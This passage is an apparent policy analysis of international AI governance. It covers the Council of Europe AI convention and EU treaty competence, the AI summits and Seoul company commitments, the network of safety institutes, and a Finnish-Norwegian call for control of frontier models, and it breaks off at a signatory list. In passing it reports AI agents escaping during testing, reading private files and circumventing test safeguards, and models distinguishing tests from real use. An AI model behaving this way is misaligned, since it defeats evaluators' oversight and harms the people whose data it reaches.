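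The EU's decision that only it should join, and not its member states, makes the threshold harder to reach. The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 member states are members but cannot ratify, so the three must come from the other 19. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

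Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a binding treaty that works mostly as a signal, because its institutions have not started work. Governments get credit for signing and have little reason to hurry into a system in which other parties examine what they have done. Portfolio also attributes slow ratification to the parliamentary votes, legal checks and sometimes new laws it requires. The EU's record fits this second explanation fairly well, since it took 20 months to ratify after signing even though it already had its AI law, but the explanation becomes less convincing each year.

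### What the convention requires

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature places duties on governments. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because of the words "or maintain", a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough can leave them as they are. The explanatory report confirms that administrative measures and non-binding guidance can also suffice.

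The convention sets out seven principles, including transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority, and must have enough information to contest a decision. Article 16, the provision closest to frontier safety, requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Parties must also assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they are not required to impose one.

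The convention does not set a capability threshold, require companies to report serious incidents or allow foreign inspectors into laboratories. Each party supervises itself through a body that must be independent and have adequate powers. Within two years of joining, each party reports to a Conference of the Parties, which is made up of government representatives and can make non-binding recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no party can take another to court under the convention.

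**Private companies.** The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, including every frontier developer selling to the public, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations to companies by enforcing the AI Act.

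Critics saw this choice as a loophole. In early 2024 a group of civil society organisations asked the negotiators in an open letter to cover the public and private sectors equally, and the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the final draft did not. The explanatory report defends the compromise as flexible. The duty to address private-sector risks is binding, but parties can meet it with voluntary measures, and the drafters expected governments that began this way to go further as their regulation of companies developed. The convention sets no deadline for this, so a government could rely on company pledges indefinitely and still argue that it was complying.

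Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention must be understood as a product of negotiations within the Council of Europe, which shaped how it covers public authorities and companies. The organisation's treaties traditionally protect people from the state and affect companies only through the rules governments impose on them.

**National security and defence.** The convention does not cover matters of national defence. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions.

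The open letter also asked the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions of this kind, since intelligence agencies are among the users whose AI can do the most damage to rights. The drafters reply that human rights treaties already cover security activities and that the exemption is narrower than it looks. It doesn't cover ordinary policing, and a dual-use system stays within the convention when a government uses it for other purposes. This reply is reasonably convincing for European states, which answer to the European Court of Human Rights, but less so for the United States or Japan, which have not accepted the jurisdiction of any comparable court.

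Like the AI Act, the convention exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, but its exemption has a wider exception. The convention still applies if testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent escaped and read strangers' private files might well meet that description. Even when the exemption applies, parties must exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research.

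The EU is unlikely to use this extra reach. Its declaration on private companies covers those "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and does not mention development. The Council decided that the EU will implement the convention only through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Other EU legislation, such as data protection law, might cover the escaped agent, but the convention gives the AI Office no new power over models in testing.

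### Why only the EU could join

Two articles of the TFEU govern the EU's power to make treaties. Under Article 216, the EU can conclude an agreement if the founding treaties or a binding EU act provide for it, if it is necessary to achieve one of the EU's objectives, or if it is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) relied on the last of these grounds. Under Article 3(2), the EU has exclusive power to conclude an agreement if an EU legislative act provides for it, if the EU needs it to exercise an internal power, or to the extent that it may affect common rules or alter their scope.

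The rule about common rules comes from a dispute over the working hours of lorry and bus crews. In the 1960s several member states negotiated the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA) through a UN commission in Geneva. In 1969 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted a regulation on the same subject. In 1970 the Council agreed that the member states would finish negotiating the ERTA and conclude it themselves. The Commission asked the Court of Justice to annul this arrangement.

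In its 1971 judgment (case 22/70) the Court held that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may no longer, individually or together, take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. Otherwise a state might be bound by conflicting limits on driving hours under Community law and a treaty. The Commission still lost the case, because the talks had begun before the regulation existed and were nearly over, and the Court accepted that changing the negotiator at that point could have made them fail.

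A treaty can fall under this rule without contradicting EU law. In 2014 the Court applied the rule to another planned Council of Europe convention, on the rights of broadcasters (C-114/12), and held that a treaty may affect common rules if it falls within an area those rules already cover to a large extent. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) follows this reasoning closely. The AI convention's scope and content "coincide to a large extent" with the AI Act, so the EU has exclusive competence and only the EU should become a party.

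This argument is stronger because the AI Act generally harmonises fully, so member states may not add stricter rules of their own on what it covers. Member states have a better case for joining a treaty themselves when EU law sets only minimum standards. In Opinion 2/91, on a labour convention about chemicals, the Court accepted in 1993 that a treaty which also sets minimum standards does not affect EU minimum rules, because states can follow whichever standard is higher.

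The AI Act was still a proposal when the Council adopted its mandate in 2022. The Council relied on existing product, data protection and equality laws and on "foreseeable future" EU rules. A member state therefore cannot safely assume that it is still free to act on a subject just because the EU has not finished legislating.

Portugal disputed the conclusion in a statement attached to the 2024 vote. National security remains each member state's sole responsibility, and the AI Act excludes it. But the convention doesn't fully exempt national security, because its exemption carries the condition about international law and democratic institutions. Portugal therefore argued that the convention covers some matters the EU has not regulated, and that the EU and its member states share the power to conclude it on those matters.

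The argument is serious because exclusive competence based on common rules extends only as far as those rules do. Its weakness is that the condition mostly restates obligations states already have. The Council did not accept the argument, but it addressed the underlying concern by telling the Commission not to discuss or take positions on national security in the Conference of the Parties. It also stated that the division of powers must be assessed separately for each future AI agreement. The precedent is therefore strongest for a frontier treaty with the same scope as the AI Act, and weaker for one that extends to defence or intelligence.

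### If member states join too

When a treaty covers some matters that belong to the EU and others that belong to its members, both usually become parties, and the treaty is called a mixed agreement. The EU and its members also often choose a mixed agreement when they share the relevant powers and national governments want their own seats. Mixed agreements take longer because every member state has to ratify them under its own constitution, and in some countries regional parliaments take part in the decision. In October 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, in southern Belgium, delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada by about two weeks.

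EU member states could still become parties to the AI convention because of a dispute over votes. Treaties that admit the EU, such as the UN climate convention, commonly give it as many votes as it has member states among the parties. No member state is a party to the AI convention, so that formula would give the EU no votes. The Council of the EU wants the EU to have 27, but the Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any other party could block that.

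If the EU doesn't get its 27 votes, the Council expects the Commission to propose a way for member states to join the convention alongside the EU, even though the EU has exclusive competence in this field. Article 2(1) TFEU allows the EU to empower member states to act in such fields. The EU did something similar in 2019, when it authorised its members to ratify an update of the Council of Europe's data protection convention. France insisted in 2024 that the Commission must make the proposal if the EU didn't get the votes. In its own statement, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action".

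Such an accession would trigger the convention's disconnection clause, Article 27(2), under which EU members apply EU law, instead of the treaty, among themselves. They must still respect the convention's object and purpose and apply it in full with other parties. The clause also covers other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. According to the explanatory report, this is meant for countries that take part in the single market without being EU members, as Norway does.

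According to the explanatory report, the clause reflects how far the EU has integrated its regulation of AI. Two EU members that already follow the AI Act in their dealings with each other would gain little from a second, vaguer set of rules, and the two sets might conflict. Other governments and some international lawyers have long objected that such clauses create two classes of party. A state outside the EU has to accept the treaty as it is, while EU members can replace it among themselves with rules that only they can change. In 2006, a study group of the UN's International Law Commission discussed the risk that such clauses erode a treaty's coherence.

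The two limits in Article 27(2) answer much of this objection. Norway or Canada could still hold an EU member to the whole convention if all three were parties. The clause has little effect for now, because it governs relations among EU members that are parties, and none are.

### What a concluded treaty does to EU law

Under Article 216(2), an agreement that the EU has concluded prevails over its regulations and directives, but the Court of Justice ranks it below the founding treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The agreement would prevail over a conflicting part of the AI Act even if Parliament and the Council had adopted that part later.

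A conflict rarely gets that far. Courts first try to interpret EU legislation so that it fits the agreement. The Court will usually test a regulation against a treaty only if the treaty's nature allows this and the provision is unconditional and precise enough to apply directly. In 2008, for example, it refused to test a directive on pollution from ships against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (C-308/06). Most of the AI convention requires governments to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so it would probably fail this test too. A treaty with a fixed compute limit or a reporting deadline in days could well pass it.

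Article 22 of the convention allows any party to give wider protection than the convention requires, so the EU can keep the stricter duties of the AI Act. Without such a clause, developers could argue that the convention set the maximum level of protection.

The EU's founding treaties limit what it can agree to. Under Article 218(11), a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court whether a planned agreement is compatible with those treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the founding treaties. In 2017 the Court used this procedure to stop an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, because several provisions did not adequately protect privacy and personal data (opinion 1/15). A frontier AI treaty under which governments shared confidential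 information could face the same scrutiny.

### Member states acting alone in international bodies

Member states belong to many organisations that the EU cannot join, and what they do there can breach EU law long before anyone signs a treaty. *Commission v Greece* (C-45/07) concerned a proposal that Greece submitted in 2005 to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The proposal dealt with how to monitor whether ships and ports were following the IMO's security rules, which the EU had already made part of its own law through a regulation.

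Greece pointed out that it had only made a proposal, that the EU was not an IMO member, and that the Commission had failed to put the idea before the relevant EU committee. The Court ruled against Greece in 2009. It held that Greece had infringed the EU's exclusive competence, because the proposal could have started a process leading to new IMO rules, which would have affected the regulation. Greece could not act alone just because the EU was not a member, since member states can act jointly in the IMO in the EU's interest. Even if the Commission had neglected its duty to cooperate, that did not entitle Greece to act alone.

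*Commission v Sweden* (C-246/07) shows that member states can also break EU law by acting alone when competence is shared. The EU and Sweden were both parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, a mixed agreement. Sweden wanted the convention to ban PFOS, a chemical used in firefighting foam. In 2005, officials in the Council were discussing which substances to propose and had left PFOS off that year's list, partly because of the financial consequences. Sweden nominated PFOS on its own that July.

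In 2010, the Court found that Sweden had breached the duty of loyal cooperation. The Council had taken no formal decision against nominating PFOS, but its discussions amounted to a common strategy, and Sweden had departed from it. It made no difference that Sweden was asking for more protection than its partners. Under the Stockholm Convention's voting rules, the EU and its member states could not both vote, so a split could have left the EU without influence over a rule that might then bind it.

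The two judgments restrict what a government may formally submit to an international body on its own. The restriction is strictest where EU rules already cover the subject, which matters for any member state considering proposing its own draft treaty on frontier AI. Governments can still argue for their views within the EU, and Sweden could have kept arguing for its PFOS proposal in the Council.

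### Texts without legal force

Article 218 applies only to binding agreements, so its sequence of mandate, signature, consent and conclusion does not cover declarations. The Court held in *Council v Commission* (C-660/13) that the Commission is still not free to sign declarations whenever it likes, even though Article 17 TEU gives it the task of representing the EU abroad outside foreign and security policy.

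The case was about money that Switzerland had agreed in 2006 to contribute to poorer EU members. After Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the EU and Switzerland negotiated an addition, which both regarded as non-binding. The Council had authorised the talks, but the Commission signed the result in November 2013 without going back to the Council for approval. The Commission considered that it had stayed within the position the Council had given it.

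In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign. Deciding whether to accept such a text is policy-making, because it requires weighing the EU's interests in its relations with another country, and Article 16 TEU gives policy-making to the Council. The Commission's power to represent the EU does not include deciding the EU's policy. The Council's authorisation of the talks was not enough, because the Council could not yet know what they would produce. The Court kept the effects of the signature in place until a new decision replaced the annulled one, so that the dispute between the institutions did not harm Switzerland and Croatia.

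The Council applied this judgment in its 2026 decision on the AI convention. It asks to be involved in forming any EU position in the Conference of the Parties, "whatever its nature", and cites Article 16 TEU as well as the rule for legally binding acts. For the same reason, a Commission president who signs a declaration on frontier AI on the EU's behalf needs the Council's approval, even though the declaration creates no legal duty. The judgment applies less clearly if she signs only to express the Commission's own support, and much then depends on whether the wording commits the EU as a whole.

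## The AI summits and the network of safety institutes

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park have relied entirely on declarations and company pledges. Governments can agree on a declaration in months because nobody has to ratify it. The four summits so far provide enough evidence to judge how well voluntary cooperation on frontier safety works.

### Four summits with a changing subject

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* affirms that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It also encourages them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. It sets no deadline and does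 not define a dangerous level of capability.

Britain also began practical work around the summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI safety institute and encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. They added that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead a report on the state of the science.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Safety was still the main subject, but leaders placed innovation and inclusivity beside it in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). In a separate statement, ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would identify when a model becomes too dangerous without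 safeguards, for example because it could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. China did not sign the ministers' statement. The next summit, in Paris, produced no shared thresholds.

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The declaration dealt mainly with access, jobs and energy use. On frontier safety, it praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Investment attracted more attention, with President Emmanuel Macron announcing €109 billion for France and the Commission launching a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU.

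The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A stronger safety text might have satisfied the British government, but it would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

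Both countries returned for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations behind the summit's declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. The signatories included China, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk. Only one of the declaration's seven "pillars" concerned secure and trusted AI. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that critics found the text too generic to protect the public.

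At the same summit, White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to TIME. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) nevertheless took the American signature as a hint that Washington may support voluntary cooperation. That is plausible, but the declaration committed its signatories to so little that signing it reveals little about what Washington would accept in a stricter text.

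Companies also made two new promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to help governments understand how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the commitments as voluntary. Neither concerns dangerous capabilities, and TIME noted that they made no overt mention of what earlier summits had tried to coordinate.

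Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. The Geneva summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rosti wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue. The summits have so far lacked such processes.

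### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific text any of the summits has produced. The first 16 signatories included nearly all the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each company had to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

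In the framework, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. It assesses its models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and monitors how close they come to the thresholds.

The company must also describe in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that its safeguards will keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Bengio particularly welcomed this promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

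The company that makes this promise also sets the threshold, tests the model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It could set the threshold so high that it keeps the promise without ever holding back a model. The text offers some protection, since outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and trusted actors such as the company's home government should help define thresholds. But the home government's role is again only "as appropriate", and companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

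Companies also promised to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still give trusted actors the details they withhold from the public. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

### What the companies delivered

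In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise by the first deadline.

By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and 12 of the 20 had published a safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had not: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

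METR found that nine of the 12 policies defined capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories had published conditions for halting both, and another five had published them for just one, although the central promise made in Seoul covered development as well as deployment.

METR's count does not show how good the policies are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. Two researchers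 scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. All the companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. None promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

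Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, as the researchers acknowledge, so the low totals are less damning than they look. Comparing companies with what their competitors had already promised is more useful. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing any provisions.

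The study scores only what companies wrote, so a company that ignored its own detailed document would do well, while one with strong internal practices would do badly if its document was brief. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and published the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached their own danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

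Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades therefore partly reflect a demanding view of what safety requires. The finding about the pause pledges depends less on that view, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

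Mistral AI, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their business customers can add their own safety controls. This may justify a different kind of framework, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published one. Meta had also released weights and still published a framework.

Britain helped to broker the Seoul commitments but had no procedure for deciding whether a company had broken them, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates. Google released the model in March 2025 and published a six-page safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was keeping them and that Britain's institute was among the model's testers.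 When a member of parliament asked for the government's assessment, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, as Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records. She added that Britain's institute was discussing with all the major developers, including Google DeepMind, how they put their safety frameworks into practice.

### The network of institutes

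The Seoul summit also led to regular cooperation between government testers. According to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has not joined. The members differ a good deal because each government decides what its institute should do, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* explains.

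After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, and Hersey and Yoo's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (2025) places the network in the same trend. The mandate also changed, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The narrower focus on measurement may have helped keep the United States involved, but it also makes the group less likely to recommend how governments should respond to a dangerous result.

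The network has run three joint testing exercises, all designed mainly to improve testing methods:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. The main lesson was that small differences in how testers set up the same test can change the score.
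- In the second exercise, which Singapore's institute reported in June 2025, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models with published weights. The prompts covered ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and five areas, such as privacy and violent crime. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and automated graders did not always agree with human reviewers.
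- In July 2025 the institutes tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The testers concentrated on problems of method and did not try to rank the models.

These results are modest but useful, because governments cannot enforce a shared capability threshold if their testers get different scores from the same model. But the exercises were not joint inspections of unreleased frontier models. The British and American institutes did more of that work bilaterally. For example, they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, using access that the company gave voluntarily.

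The network's members have since met again in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that participants in the international AI meetings of summer 2026 generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the institutes.

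The AI Office represents the Commission in the network. Most other members study models and advise governments, whereas the Office also enforces the AI Act. It can apply methods developed by the network in its own evaluations under the Act, but the Act's confidentiality rule limits which results it may share with the other members.

France has its own seat in the network alongside the Commission. This causes little legal difficulty while the network only compares methods. If members began to negotiate rules that could affect the AI Act, France would have to coordinate its position with the EU, for the reasons the Court of Justice gave in the shipping case against Greece.

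### A shared scientific report

The report that Britain commissioned from Bengio became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition, and a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) advises them.

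The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It notes where experts disagree and makes no policy recommendations. Unlike the UN's climate panel, whose governments approve its main summary line by line, Bengio's team keeps control of the text. This makes the report quicker to produce, but governments have not committed to its conclusions.

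The 2026 edition found that models had become more likely to distinguish between a test and real use. This bears directly on the institutes' work, because a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. Annual publication is slow for findings like this, and the team added two shorter updates in late 2025. Even so, the 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could not take that disclosure into account.

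### Are the summits worth holding?

The main argument for the summits is speed. Little more than six months after Bletchley, and before the AI Act had entered into force, the hosts had persuaded 16 developers to promise limits on their own models. The EU took much longer to join the Council of Europe's convention, which contains no capability thresholds. The summits also involve the companies that control the models and know most about them.

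The summits reach agreements quickly but have been less effective at following up on them. Each host chooses a new subject, no permanent staff keeps track of old promises, and no later summit has formally reviewed the Seoul commitments. Work on shared thresholds lapsed for these reasons. Later summits have drawn more countries without producing stronger promises on safety. Defenders of the wider agenda can still argue that it raised participation from 28 countries at Bletchley to about 90 in New Delhi, and the countries that joined have good reasons to care about access to AI.

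Competition would strain these pledges even if every company had signed in good faith, though some critics blame the companies for the weak results. The Seoul text gave all the signatories similar duties at the same time, which should have helped, but it let each company write its own thresholds and gave nobody the job of checking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) offers a slightly more hopeful comparison. Of the 16 companies assessed on an earlier set of American pledges, the six best performers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. Regular work between competitors may therefore improve compliance, although more careful companies may also be more likely to join.

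### From the Seoul commitments to the EU Code

Legislators have made more use of the Seoul commitments than later summits have. The EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter Bengio helped to draft, contains a version of most of them:

| Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Adopt a framework and give it to the AI Office |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |
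| Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Continue only if the risks are acceptable under the company's own framework |
| Explain whether outsiders take part in assessments | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Share sensitive details with trusted actors, "as appropriate" | Send the AI Office a report before placing a model on the market |

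The rule on risk tiers, which METR quotes, improves on the Seoul text by requiring a company to always define at least one level of danger beyond that of its current model. The last row matters most to Europe. The Seoul text names a company's home government as a recipient of confidential details, which for most frontier developers is the US government. Under the Code, the AI Office receives this information for any frontier model that a signatory sells in the EU. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Seoul text does not.

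California has taken up the same idea. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break it, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company can still write a weak framework under this law or the EU Code. But the AI Act's own duties apply regardless of the framework's contents, so a developer that loosens its public pledge still has to reduce the risks of the models it sells in Europe.

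## The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI models

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN's headquarters in New York. As a declaration, it is not binding, but it deals only with frontier models, unlike the later summit texts. It also asks governments to consider a permanent institution, which the summits have lacked.

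The two leaders put the call together in little more than a week. Støre was already contacting colleagues abroad by 16 September, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to Støre's message in ten minutes with "Of course. We're in", according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The two-page text contains three requests, addressed to companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to UN members.

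### Testing and outside evaluation

According to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, companies should develop "transparent safety protocols", which include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.

The call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make testing compulsory for all of them, and the call does not ask governments to pass such a law. A company can rewrite its own testing policy, as several developers have done with their pledges to pause. The signatories may well intend to legislate, since the text is compatible with legislation, but a government could also rely on company promises without contradicting the call.

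The value of the independent evaluation depends on what "sufficient access" means. An evaluator who can only use the finished product, with its safeguards on, learns how well the safeguards work. To find out what the model could do if someone removed them, the evaluator needs a version without them and enough time to work with it. The call does not specify these details or who decides whether an evaluator is qualified. It still goes further on outside evaluation than Article 55 of the AI Act, and is closer to the EU's Code of Practice.

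Testing before deployment would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, because the models involved were being tested when they escaped. The call cites AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" as one reason to act, but none of its requests specifically addresses containing a model during a test. A good safety protocol would cover containment, and the call's general wording leaves room for it. The call also does not define deployment, so, as with the AI Act, it is unclear how it applies to models that a company uses only internally.

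### Standards, incident reports and access to expertise

Under the call, governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate" common standards and be more open with one another, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. It does not define a serious incident or specify who would receive the reports. The AI Office could take part only within the limits of the AI Act's confidentiality rule.

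Governments should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa are among the signatories. Most African governments have no institute that could examine a frontier model. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, presented in November (Mediafax, *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*).

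A government without its own testers has to trust either the developer or another government. It might reasonably prefer to trust an international body, so this request gives poorer countries a reason to support the institution the call proposes next.

### An institution that could convene states

The Finnish and Norwegian call is for the UN's member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would be able to set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

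These verbs are cautious. Countries could explore an institution without ever founding one. An institution that enables verification might only publish methods and train inspectors, leaving the checking to governments. Convening states means calling a meeting, and the text does not say that the meeting could order a developer to stop. In a summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB, the institution would summon the states that cross the limits, which would be closer to an accusation (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). In the English text, all states would meet because a model had reached a certain level, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

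Suppose a developer trained a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Before the institution could convene anyone, governments would have to agree that this ability was a threshold and choose a test to detect it. Someone would then have to run the test and report the result to the institution. The developer might not want to report it, and its home government might want to keep it secret. Governments have not got past the first step, because the work on shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul lapsed.

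As Hindustan Times points out, governments would still have to negotiate these details. The call also sets no budget, deadline or membership rules for the institution, and it does not identify the existing mechanisms it refers to.

Stubb and Støre seem to want more than their call contains. In the announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb encourages UN members to act to establish such bodies, which goes further than exploring the idea. Støre adds that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. The call itself does not ask anyone to slow down, as noted in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays reporting by Politico.

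Stubb told Politico that his "personal preference" was a body inside the UN modelled on the nuclear agency, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea only because it came under the UN. Støre said he would be glad to see the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency take up the subject, since both groups are more focused than the UN. This flexibility makes the proposal easier to support, but its supporters may therefore have quite different institutions in mind.

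### Who signed and who did not

The launch list has 22 names:

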